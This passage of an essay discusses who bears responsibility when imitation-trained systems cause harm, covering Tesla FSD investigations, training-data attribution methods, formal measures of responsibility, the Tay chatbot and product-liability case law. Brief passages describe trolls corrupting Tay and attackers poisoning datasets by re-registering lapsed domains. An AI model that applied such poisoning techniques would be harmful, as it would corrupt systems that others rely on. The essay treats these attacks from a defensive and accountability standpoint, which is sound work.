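A second file concerns Tesla's Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a supervising driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and an estimated fleet of 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. The agency is still deciding whether to open a probe, although Claims Journal's headline, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), already calls the review one. NHTSA has 120 days from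 receiving the petition to decide, so the deadline is about 21 January 2027 (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

### Speed limits and cycle streets in Belgium

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and Belgium and a few other countries followed. In July, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system over three days and about 400 km. Its findings appear in a Reuters report published by Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

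The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. But the group found it cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them when it didn't have to.

Johanna.be asked RDW and the Flemish transport ministry to reconsider their approvals. RDW said it would take the report into account in its monitoring. The ministry replied that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time, and that the driver must correct its mistakes. More training may well help a car that misses signs, but it will not necessarily correct a habit that appears in most of the recordings.

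### Copied habits and other faults

The car may have sped in the Belgian 30 km/h zones because of how its software chooses between conflicting information, rather than because it copied the many people who drive too fast on such streets. The group noticed that the car's screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h just after it had recognised a 30 km/h sign. At 44 km/h, the car was below the limit it displayed. The software may, for instance, give an outdated map priority over a sign.

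Copying could still contribute, since a network trained on human driving may associate narrow city streets with a speed of about 44 km/h regardless of the posted limit. A tester could drive on streets where the screen correctly shows 30. If the car still averages 44 there, a wrong limit is not the main cause of the speeding. Repeating the drive on empty streets would help distinguish a learned habit from a function that raises the speed to match other vehicles.

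Overtaking cyclists is legal on most roads, so recordings of good drivers contain plenty of it. On a Belgian cycle street, cars have to stay behind cyclists. If the training data contain few cycle streets, or nothing that distinguishes them from other streets, the network will treat all streets alike. It would then break the law by copying something that was legal where the demonstrators did it. This explanation is plausible because Belgium is not among the eight countries where Tesla reports collecting the most hand-driven training data. Alternatively, Belgian drivers in the recordings may have broken the rule themselves.

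Imitation explains the red-light cases less well. People who run red lights usually do so just after the light has changed. They seldom stop, wait and then drive into the junction while it is still red. According to the Sina article, investigators took this behaviour as a sign that the software may have seen the light and made the wrong decision. NHTSA's summary does not draw that conclusion, and it mentions complaints that the car displayed the wrong signal. A car could stop for a red light and then drive on because it mistook another lane's green arrow for its own.

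The error could instead have come from what the network learned. American drivers often stop at a red light and then legally turn right, and they stop at stop signs and drive on when the road is clear. A network might wrongly learn from this that a car should move off once it has stopped at a clear junction. This idea could be tested using the car's logs. If the software recorded a green light when the car set off, it misread the signal. If it recorded a red light, the fault lies in the decision to move.

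The repeated failures at Joppa resemble the errors at the crossing with the hedge, where something about the place causes them. The cars could have copied this fault only if human drivers run that light unusually often, which the police could check by watching the junction. A confusing signal or a mistake in the map seems more likely. The same goes for cars that turned the wrong way into a road despite the signs, since few people do that and the labellers should have rejected any clip that showed it.

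In a separate inquiry, NHTSA is examining how FSD performs in poor visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency has upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis. According to the Sina article, it found that the software had failed to detect in time that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras.

The evidence on the Robotaxis is too limited to favour any explanation. Human drivers often speed near schools, and the cars may have learned this from them. The cars may also have misjudged whether the school-zone limit was in force, since such limits can apply only at certain hours or while lights are flashing. The videos alone cannot show which limit the software was using.

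A July 2025 crash in New Jersey looks closest to the stop sign example. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and hit another car, killing the other driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had told NHTSA the car's driver-assistance system was on. Tesla withheld other parts of its report from the public, and the system may have been either FSD or Autopilot. Basic Autopilot is not designed to stop for signs, so the crash may have had nothing to do with how drivers in the training data behaved at stop signs.

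### Evidence that could identify a copied violation

The logs that NHTSA requested can show whether a car failed to detect a sign or detected it and drove on. A car that detected the sign could have driven on because of a programmed rule, a copied habit or a mistake in what it learned. Tesla's code would show any rule like the one behind the recalled feature. The software version also matters because the inquiry covers every version of FSD, and Tesla's reliance on imitation has changed over time.

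To identify a copied habit, investigators would need to know how the demonstrators drove in similar situations, especially in the clips that passed grading. If half of the accepted clips from 30 km/h zones show speeding, imitation is a much stronger explanation than if almost none do.

Even without the clips, the car's behaviour could provide evidence that it copied a violation from people. A policy that copies people should break the rules under the same conditions as they do. In the earlier example, drivers rolled through the stop sign far less often when a police car stood at the corner. If a Tesla slowed down for a parked police car but not for a similar van, a misread sign would not easily explain the difference, and an engineer is unlikely to have written such a rule. If the Tesla did not slow down, the network could still have copied the speeding from people without learning to notice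 the police.

Much of the evidence is not public. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted its explanations of two crashes in which its cars stopped in live traffic lanes, and that the Dutch approval file is sealed. Electrek reports that NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

The most direct test would be to retrain the network without the clips that show a particular violation and see whether the car still commits it. Only Tesla has the data to do this, and retraining a large network for every suspected habit would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to trace an action to the clips that led to it.

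## Tracing a harmful act back to demonstrations

For the 100 drivers at the stop sign, anyone can calculate the effect of retraining by hand. Without the 70 recordings of rolling stops, the cloned car would learn only from the 30 drivers who stopped, and it would always stop. Without one of the 70, it would roll 69 times in 99, or 69.7 per cent of the time instead of 70. If the car always takes its most probable action, leaving out any one driver changes nothing. Together, the drivers who rolled clearly caused the car's habit, but each made almost no difference, or none.

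### The cost of retraining

A designer would have to train 100,000 more networks to test each recording in a set of 100,000 separately. Testing combinations is harder, since there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> ways to leave out some of just 100 recordings.

The result of retraining also depends on chance. Networks start from random parameters and receive their data in a random order, so two training runs on identical data produce cars that drive differently. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore compares the range of models that training could produce with and without an example. In a small curve-fitting task, leaving out one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more.

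After a collision, people usually want to know about the car involved. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes this question from how a newly trained model would behave on average. If the designer repeats the original training run with the same starting parameters and data order, leaving out only one demonstration, any difference in the car's behavior is due to that demonstration. The designer needs detailed records of the run to do this, so it matters which records the law requires designers to keep.

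### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics. The method works out how the model would change if the example counted very slightly less, then extrapolates to removing it altogether:

1. Choose a measure *f* of the behaviour, such as the probability of rolling, and compute its gradient ∇*f*, which gives its sensitivity to each parameter.
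2. Compute ∇ℓ(*z*), the gradient of the loss on the training example *z*. It shows how strongly the example pulls on each parameter.
3. Compute the Hessian *H*, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists a change.
4. Combine the three, where *n* is the number of training examples:

$$f(\text{without } z) - f(\text{with } z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

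At the stop sign, the only parameter is *q*, the probability of rolling, so all these quantities are ordinary numbers. Since *f* is *q* itself, ∇*f* is 1. The curvature at *q* = 0.7 is 1/0.7 + 1/0.3, or 4.76, and the gradient for a rolling driver is −1/0.7. The formula gives a change of −0.00300, and the true change is −0.00303.

The method is much less accurate for the whole group. Adding up the estimates for all 70 drivers predicts that the car would still roll 49 per cent of the time without them, when in fact it would never roll. It extends a straight line from the present model, but the true effect curves away from that line as more data is removed.

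*H* has one row and one column for each parameter, so researchers have to approximate it for a large network. The derivation also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets both conditions, but neural networks usually do not meet them.

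*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) identified three main reasons why influence estimates differ from the results of retraining in neural networks. First, retraining starts from scratch, whereas the estimate starts from the finished network. Second, the term researchers add to stabilize the calculation also keeps the parameters near their current values. Third, designers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. For most networks, errors from the straight-line approximation and from inexact arithmetic were at least ten times smaller.

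Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the present network would change if it lost the example but kept its other predictions much the same. This estimate helps a designer find mislabelled data, but it does not show whether a car trained without the example would have stopped before injuring a cyclist.

Ilyas and Engstrom come much closer to answering her question by working backwards through every step of the original training run. To test their method, they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the data, retrained the models and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more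 of the data, up to 20 per cent, and some training procedures need changes before the method works. Tracing each output takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, which may be practical for one fatal collision but not for every complaint about a fleet.

### Tracing a robot's failures

Whether a robot succeeds at a task depends on many actions in a row. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extended influence functions to whole demonstrations and whole attempts at a task. They train a policy, let it attempt the task *m* times, and give each attempt τ a result *R*(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. Each demonstration *d* then gets a score:

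$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in d} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

*I* is an estimate of how much more probable the robot's action *a*′ would become if the demonstrated action *a* counted slightly more in training, and *T* is the number of steps. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful attempts more probable, and a low score if it did so for the actions in failures. The designer can drop the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

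In one experiment, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. A policy retrained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

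The demonstrators who slid the bin had done nothing wrong, because sliding worked when they did it. Their low scores meant only that their demonstrations contributed to later failures.

The same was true when the robot had to pull a book off a shelf. Each demonstrator chose a suitable movement, pulling horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top, but most of the horizontal pulls happened to have a white background. The policy learned to respond to the background and succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Selecting the data with CUPID raised this to 84 per cent.

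The scores can be unstable. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used its own version of CUPID to rank the same 300 demonstrations three times, each time with a newly trained policy and new test runs. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31. Any two of the top-75 lists shared 27 to 29 demonstrations, compared with about 19 expected by chance.

They then averaged the three rankings and kept the best 225 demonstrations. The policy succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 79.7 per cent when trained on all the data, a difference that could be due to chance. There was little to gain from filtering, because Agia and colleagues had also found that removing almost any demonstration for this simulated task hurt performance. But a demonstrator whose recording ranks near the bottom in one run could reasonably ask for a second run.

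*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for robot models with billions of parameters, cutting it from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours for a set of 50 tasks. On six tasks with real robots, a model trained on the selected two-thirds of the data succeeded in 68 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for all the data and 50 per cent for a random two-thirds. A ranking can improve a dataset even if it is wrong about many individual demonstrations, because the errors partly cancel out, but accusing one demonstrator requires more accuracy.

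### Tracing the output of language models

Grosse and others applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Retraining models of that size to check the results would take a huge amount of compute, so the best checks come from small models.

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without any sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have come from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences rated most influential were among those removed.

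The best result was 86 per cent, for sentences like "There are few cars". For the other three grammatical patterns, the best results were between 30 and 51 per cent, and for facts the best was 35 per cent. Of the four patterns, influence functions did worst on the use of words like "himself", for which an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. In one test, two-thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names. Such sentences may have contributed, since deleting the supporting sentences for facts found in Wikipedia lowered the model's accuracy on those facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation and "unwarranted blame".

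Some attribution errors have a simple technical cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that follow the training run step by step. These methods usually assume a simpler training algorithm than language model developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation between the estimated and true effects of leaving an example out of one training step from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Those were the best cases, in which each step changed the model very little. With larger steps, the corrected figure for Llama was only 0.28.

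Different attribution methods can also point to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a lawsuit, both sides would have a reason to do this.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant training examples make attribution less accurate. This is a particular problem for accepted violations, which almost by definition appear in many demonstrations. If 70,000 recordings show rolling stops, even a perfect method would attribute practically no influence to any one of them.

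### Degrees of causation

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, yet it seems wrong to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause the result. They therefore count how many other things would have to change before a contribution became decisive. If *k* is the smallest such number, the contribution's *degree of responsibility* is

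$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a car rolls through the stop sign only if more than half of its demonstrators did, as a low-temperature policy does. The drivers who stopped have a degree of 0, and each driver who rolled through it has the degree in the last column.

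| Demonstrators | Number who rolled | Other changes needed | Degree for each who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 70 | 19 | 1/20 |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 19,999 | 1/20,000 |

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility. However, a court could not use the degrees of responsibility to divide damages, because they need not add up to 1. If seven drivers each have a degree of 1/2, their degrees total 3.5.

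Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person knew or should have known. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible, weighted by probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

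Suppose a driver who rolled thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that her recording would be used to train such a car, and would have guessed the figures in the last row of the table. Her degree of blame for the car's rolling is then 0.01 × 1/20,000, or one in two million.

### Shapley shares and sequences of decisions

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, does give shares that add up to 1. To calculate it, we consider every order in which the contributors could change their behaviour one at a time. In each order, one person's change is the first to prevent the harm, and a contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which their change is the first to do so. The seven rolling drivers out of ten are interchangeable, so each gets 1/7. With 70,000 rolling drivers, each gets 1/70,000.

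The two measures also differ when contributors have unequal power. Suppose preventing a harm required action by the designer and at least one of two data suppliers. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each needed one other person to act. But the designer's action completes the prevention in four of the six possible orders of acting, and each supplier's in only one, so their Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses an example with this structure to argue that the Chockler–Halpern measure does not reflect that one party is needed in every solution. It also notes that one advantage of the measure is that its values can be compared between cases.

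Contributions are harder to separate when several parties act in turn, as when a designer releases a car, the car brakes late, and a supervisor has a second to take over. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou and others compared ways of dividing blame in such sequences. They concluded that no method is best, because the properties people want from a division of blame conflict. They judged the parties by the results of their actions, but noted that one could instead ask whether each party followed the rules.

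That study divides blame for average performance, such as a fleet's collision rate. A later study, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), deals with specific events, such as a single collision. The distinction matters for the supervisor because someone who prevents most collisions may still have been looking at a phone during this one.

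### Many hands and one decisive choice

When many people cause an outcome, it is hard to assign moral responsibility for it. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines those barriers for machine learning. Imitation learning is an extreme case because the people involved can include thousands of strangers who never knew they were contributing.

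Under the Chockler–Halpern measure, each driver's degree of responsibility falls towards zero as more people roll through stop signs, while the car's behaviour stays the same.

But a small degree of responsibility does not settle whether somebody deserves blame. A driver's degree falls when others did the same thing, even though she drove no better. If all ten marksmen had live bullets and hit the prisoner at the same moment, each would have a degree of only 1/10, and few people would excuse them for that reason. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they consider necessary for moral judgements. A better reason to excuse the driver is that she could not have foreseen the collision, which would be true even if hers had been the only recording.

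A single choice by the designer can outweigh all the drivers. If the designer had added a rule to stop at every stop sign, the car would have stopped even though 70,000 of its 100,000 demonstrators rolled. No other change was needed, so leaving the rule out has a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/20,000 for each driver who rolled.

Shapley shares make this contrast look smaller. They give the designer about 29 per cent and the drivers together 71 per cent, because 20,000 drivers could also have prevented the rolling by stopping. The calculation treats this as a real possibility, although the drivers did not know one another and could not coordinate. The Chockler–Halpern comparison is more useful here for deciding who should have acted differently.

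Low-temperature output can also be the deciding factor. It makes the car roll on every approach instead of 70 in 100, so on the other 30 the car rolls only because of the temperature setting. If just 51 per cent of drivers rolled, that would be true of 49 approaches in 100.

The designer is usually a company, so the problem of many hands can arise again within it. Suppose three reviewers all approve the car. If any one of them could have blocked its release, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If blocking it took two votes, each has a degree of 1/2. If a committee of 21 decides by majority and approves the car unanimously, each member has a degree of only 1/11, so a company can reduce each member's degree of responsibility just by enlarging the committee.

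## Whether the sources of the data should answer

A driver is not excused just because she contributed very little to the car's learned behavior, so whether a data source deserves blame depends mostly on what the source knew and controlled. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes creators of data from hosts, who store it and may not know that it is part of a dataset, and from users, who select it and train on it. Creators may never find out that a developer has gathered their data from the internet.

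### Motorists and other unwitting demonstrators

The case for blaming the 70 drivers who rolled is that many of them broke the law knowingly. People also have some duty to set a good example, which is why many adults wait at a red pedestrian light when a child is beside them.

An adult can see the child who may copy him, but most drivers don't know that a machine may one day copy them. Even a driver who knows that her car sends recordings to its manufacturer has no say in which ones the company uses. Tesla's engineers said they trained only on people who had handled a situation well, so a customer could reasonably expect the company to throw out her worst driving.

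*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes grading each contributor's responsibility by how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert also writes that everyone in the "village" that raises an AI has a duty of care. But a driver on her way to work had no intentions about any AI, so on Hilbert's scale her responsibility for the collision would be close to zero.

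Making the driver pay would not do much good either. She can already get a fine for rolling through a stop sign, and the remote chance of a lawsuit over a machine's driving would hardly make her more careful. It might well persuade her to stop sharing recordings, and careful drivers would have the same reason to stop.

### A teacher whose pupil repeats an error

Suppose a driving instructor tells a pupil that it is fine to roll through a stop sign when the road is empty. A year after passing the test, the pupil rolls through one and hits a cyclist. Most people would blame both the pupil and the instructor, who knew that the pupil would copy her, had agreed to teach the rules, chose what to demonstrate and could have corrected the pupil's habits. None of this applies to a stranger whom the pupil once saw rolling through a stop sign, and the recorded drivers are more like the stranger.

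The comparison also fails on the pupil's side. A human pupil gets most of the blame because they can read the traffic code and doubt the instructor. A cloned policy can do neither, since its training rewards only agreement with the demonstrations. Only the designer can exercise the judgement expected of a pupil, and the designer also chooses the teachers and decides whether the pupil has passed. Hilbert likewise treats selecting the data as the developer's work and compares it to a child's upbringing and schooling.

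### Paid operators and annotators

A person paid to operate a robot so that a machine can learn from the recordings is much closer to a teacher. She knows that a machine will copy her and has agreed to do the job with care. If she rushes through her shift, she lets her employer down.

However, she often cannot tell that she is doing it badly. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that novice operators often complete a task in ways that make poor training data. They move inefficiently, correct themselves repeatedly or work close to the limits of the robot's joints. The researchers built a system that explains after each attempt what was wrong with it. In a pilot study with three novices and two tasks, the operator who received this feedback improved faster than the others. With so few people, the difference could be due to individual talent,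 but an operator who hears only that the task succeeded has little reason to change anything.

Some faults in the recordings come from the equipment rather than the operator. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) notes that the robot's build limits its poses, the control interface affects how operators move, and the sensors and their calibration determine how the log represents those movements. Gao and colleagues add that when a robot follows a person's body movements, its controller can introduce deviations, and they recommend recording the difference between the intended and executed motion. Without that record, an investigator may blame the operator for an error the controller caused.

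Annotators, who label or grade data, vouch for it in a sense, but usually by someone else's standard. If Tesla's labellers rated a smooth rolling stop as five-star driving, they may have been doing what the company asked.

Annotators may also have little power over how they work. In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Dzieza reports on a class action in California against the annotation company Surge AI. The complaint alleges that Surge wrongly classifies its workers as contractors, tightly controls how and when they work, and does not pay them for extensive training and testing. If the allegations are true, that degree of control is a reason for the company to answer for careless labels, as employers generally do for their employees' work. That reason does not extend to labels an annotator falsifies on purpose.

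### Tay and deliberate bad teaching

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn conversational habits from people on Twitter. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, including one that called the Holocaust "made up", and Microsoft shut it down. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay learned from the tweets that users sent it, and trolls had tried to make it say offensive things. The abuse also reached people who had done little to provoke it, including a journalist for MIT Technology Review who received an obscene reply to a harmless message about two pop singers.

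The trolls are the easiest data source to blame because they chose their messages to corrupt the chatbot.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Tay's developers still had to answer for its behavior. Peter Lee of Microsoft had said that a coordinated attack exploited a vulnerability in Tay, despite extensive filtering and stress tests. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky respond that software that learns from the public always has this vulnerability. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", because developers who cannot know in advance what such software will learn should expect it to learn something they did not anticipate and take precautions before releasing it.

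Staff could have taken the obvious precaution of checking Tay's messages before they were posted on its first day. The public would then have seen none of the abuse, and the trolls would not have known whether their attack had worked. Miller and colleagues also want developers to control what such software learns from at first, test it for longer and be open about what they do not know. They would like something similar to the review boards that approve university experiments on people.

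If the maxim is taken literally, anyone who releases unpredictable software would be at fault, including nearly every developer of a modern AI system. The case against Microsoft can rest on a weaker principle. Abuse was common on Twitter and the developers had built filters, so they had evidently thought about offensive output. Lee accepted full responsibility for not having foreseen the attack.

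Miller and colleagues also say that developers, trainers and the software share responsibility. Porter and colleagues would leave out the software, but the argument about Microsoft doesn't depend on the software being responsible. Blaming the trolls fully does not reduce Microsoft's blame, because each failed in a different duty.

English law may be more lenient towards developers. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce concludes that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when bad actors misuse an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous. Miller and colleagues would presumably call a chatbot that learns from strangers in public obviously dangerous.

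Attackers can also corrupt training data without talking to the machine. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* describes how they can re-register lapsed web domains or accounts that a dataset draws on, then supply new content the next time somebody updates or uses the dataset. The attacker deserves the blame but may be impossible to find, so in practice whoever publishes the dataset or trains on it has to guard against the attack.

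### How courts treat faulty information

Publishers of datasets have more control than recorded drivers or paid operators, because they decide what to include. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) discusses LAION, the non-profit that curated the image datasets others used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It concludes that the liability of dataset creators needs to be considered separately from that of model trainers, although it is about copyright, not injuries. A publisher who offers recordings as examples of good driving vouches for them. But the publisher may not know whether a buyer plans to build a self-driving taxi or study traffic jams, and has no control over how the buyer trains and tests.

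Courts have long heard claims from people hurt by relying on faulty information. In the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher, holding that strict product liability applies to tangible things and that the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they know. On negligence, the court held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate, or to print a warning, since it would have to investigate the contents to know what to warn about. The plaintiffs suggested restricting strict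 liability to books that teach inherently dangerous activities, but the court did not believe anyone could draw that line.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an error in an Austrian newspaper, which recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium, so the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The publisher, printer and author were therefore not strictly liable under the EU's product liability directive, though national courts could still hold someone liable on other grounds, such as fault.

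American courts have been much stricter about aeronautical charts. The California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) arose from the crash of a small jet near Saranac Lake, New York, in 1972. The plaintiff sued over the airport's approach chart. According to the *Winter* opinion, the trial judge thought that strict liability applied only to things that are physically dangerous in themselves. The appeal court reversed, remarking that few goods could be more lethal than a navigation aid that, contrary to its own design standards, omits the highest ground around a landing site.

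The Ninth Circuit listed three other decisions that treated charts as products and explained why mushroom guides are different. It compared a chart, as a highly technical tool, to a compass, and a guide to a book about how to use one. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce might also count as a product.

### Whether a dataset is more like a book or a chart

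A log of steering angles is more like the chart. Nobody reads it for its ideas, and a designer uses it to build a machine. The court's worry about discouraging authors therefore applies less to the log, though it still matters for the books and articles in a language model's training data.

But the chart in the *Fluor* case was wrong about the ground, while a recording of a driver rolling through a stop sign is accurate. If a publisher describes the dataset as "100 drivers at a stop sign", nothing in it is false, however badly they drove. The dataset resembles the faulty chart if the publisher calls them law-abiding drivers, if the labels are wrong, or if a badly calibrated sensor records the braking half a second late. A publisher should therefore answer for the description and the accuracy of the recording, but not for the driving.

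Two cases cited in the *Winter* opinion fit this distinction. In one, a court held the magazine *Good Housekeeping* liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and awarded its seal of approval. In the other, a court did not hold a truck association liable for injuries from products that manufacturers had built to its published standards. The association resembles the publisher of a dataset that many companies use, so the second case suggests that such a publisher would not automatically be liable for everything others build with the dataset.

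A designer also has time to inspect a dataset, train on it and test the result before anyone's safety depends on it, while a pilot in a snowstorm has to trust the chart. The case for holding a dataset's publisher responsible is therefore weaker for faults that a reasonable inspection would find, such as 70 rolling stops in 100 recordings, than for faults that only the publisher could know about.

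The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, but not information, as a product. Its definition of a component, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *The new product liability*, includes any item or raw material integrated into a product. A dataset could therefore arguably be excluded as information or covered as a component.

### Claims and proposals since 2025

Whittaker notes that very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts, so they have had little opportunity to settle the matter. The closest case to a claim against a data supplier appears to be *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns a chatbot linked to the suicide of a 14-year-old. Google is also a defendant, and Sayidali, in a legal commentary on the case, discusses whether it can be liable as the maker of a component. Hilbert explains that Google remained in the case because it had allegedly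 contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks. That early ruling did not decide whether Google was at fault. By analogy, a firm that sold recordings for training cars, knowing that most showed violations, would be at greater risk of liability than one that did not know what the buyer planned to do with them.

Legal writers differ on who should face claims over bad data. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) interprets Indian consumer law as broad enough to treat both data providers and model developers as manufacturers. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts should classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The defect would then be in the finished AI system, so the natural defendant would be the company that made it.

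Hilbert admits that existing law has trouble dividing liability when one company supplies the data, another trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. One suggested approach follows American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which holds each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This might work between companies that keep records and carry insurance. If it were extended to individual drivers, thousands of people would have to prove that their recordings did no harm, and current attribution methods are not reliable enough for that.

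Companies can also settle the question among themselves. According to Whittaker, contracts will generally be the main way to divide liability within an AI supply chain in England. A designer who needs recordings of lawful driving can have the supplier promise that the driving was lawful, and claim damages if it was not. The contract does not bind the cyclist, who can still sue whoever owed her a duty.

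In many of the best-known lawsuits over training data, the sources are the plaintiffs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case that Getty Images brought against Stability AI, in which an American judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss trademark claims over generated images with distorted Getty watermarks. These disputes are about rights, not injuries, but they show how little say many sources have over the use of their work. It would be unfair to take people's work without asking them and then hold them liable for the mistakes in it.

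### Disclosing faults instead of paying for them

A duty to disclose is a much lighter burden on a data source than a duty to compensate. The publisher has to say what is in the dataset and how it was made, but does not have to compensate everyone harmed by a machine trained on it. This duty suits publishers and companies that employ operators, since they have the information. It makes little sense for motorists who do not know that anyone is recording them for this purpose.

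*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes five documents, modelled on those software engineers write. Each has a named owner, so that nobody can use the problem of many hands to avoid responsibility. The last column applies them to the stop sign.

| Document | What it explains | Possible entry for the stop sign recordings |
|---|---|---|
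| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, and for what | Training cars to obey stop signs |
| Design document | How the data will meet the requirements, and with what trade-offs | Use ordinary drivers, because professionals cost more |
| Implementation diary | What happened during collection, and why | A hedge hid the sign at one crossing |
| Testing report | Whether the data meet the requirements and are safe to use | 70 of 100 drivers did not stop |
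| Maintenance plan | How somebody will find and correct errors | Check again when the hedge is cut |

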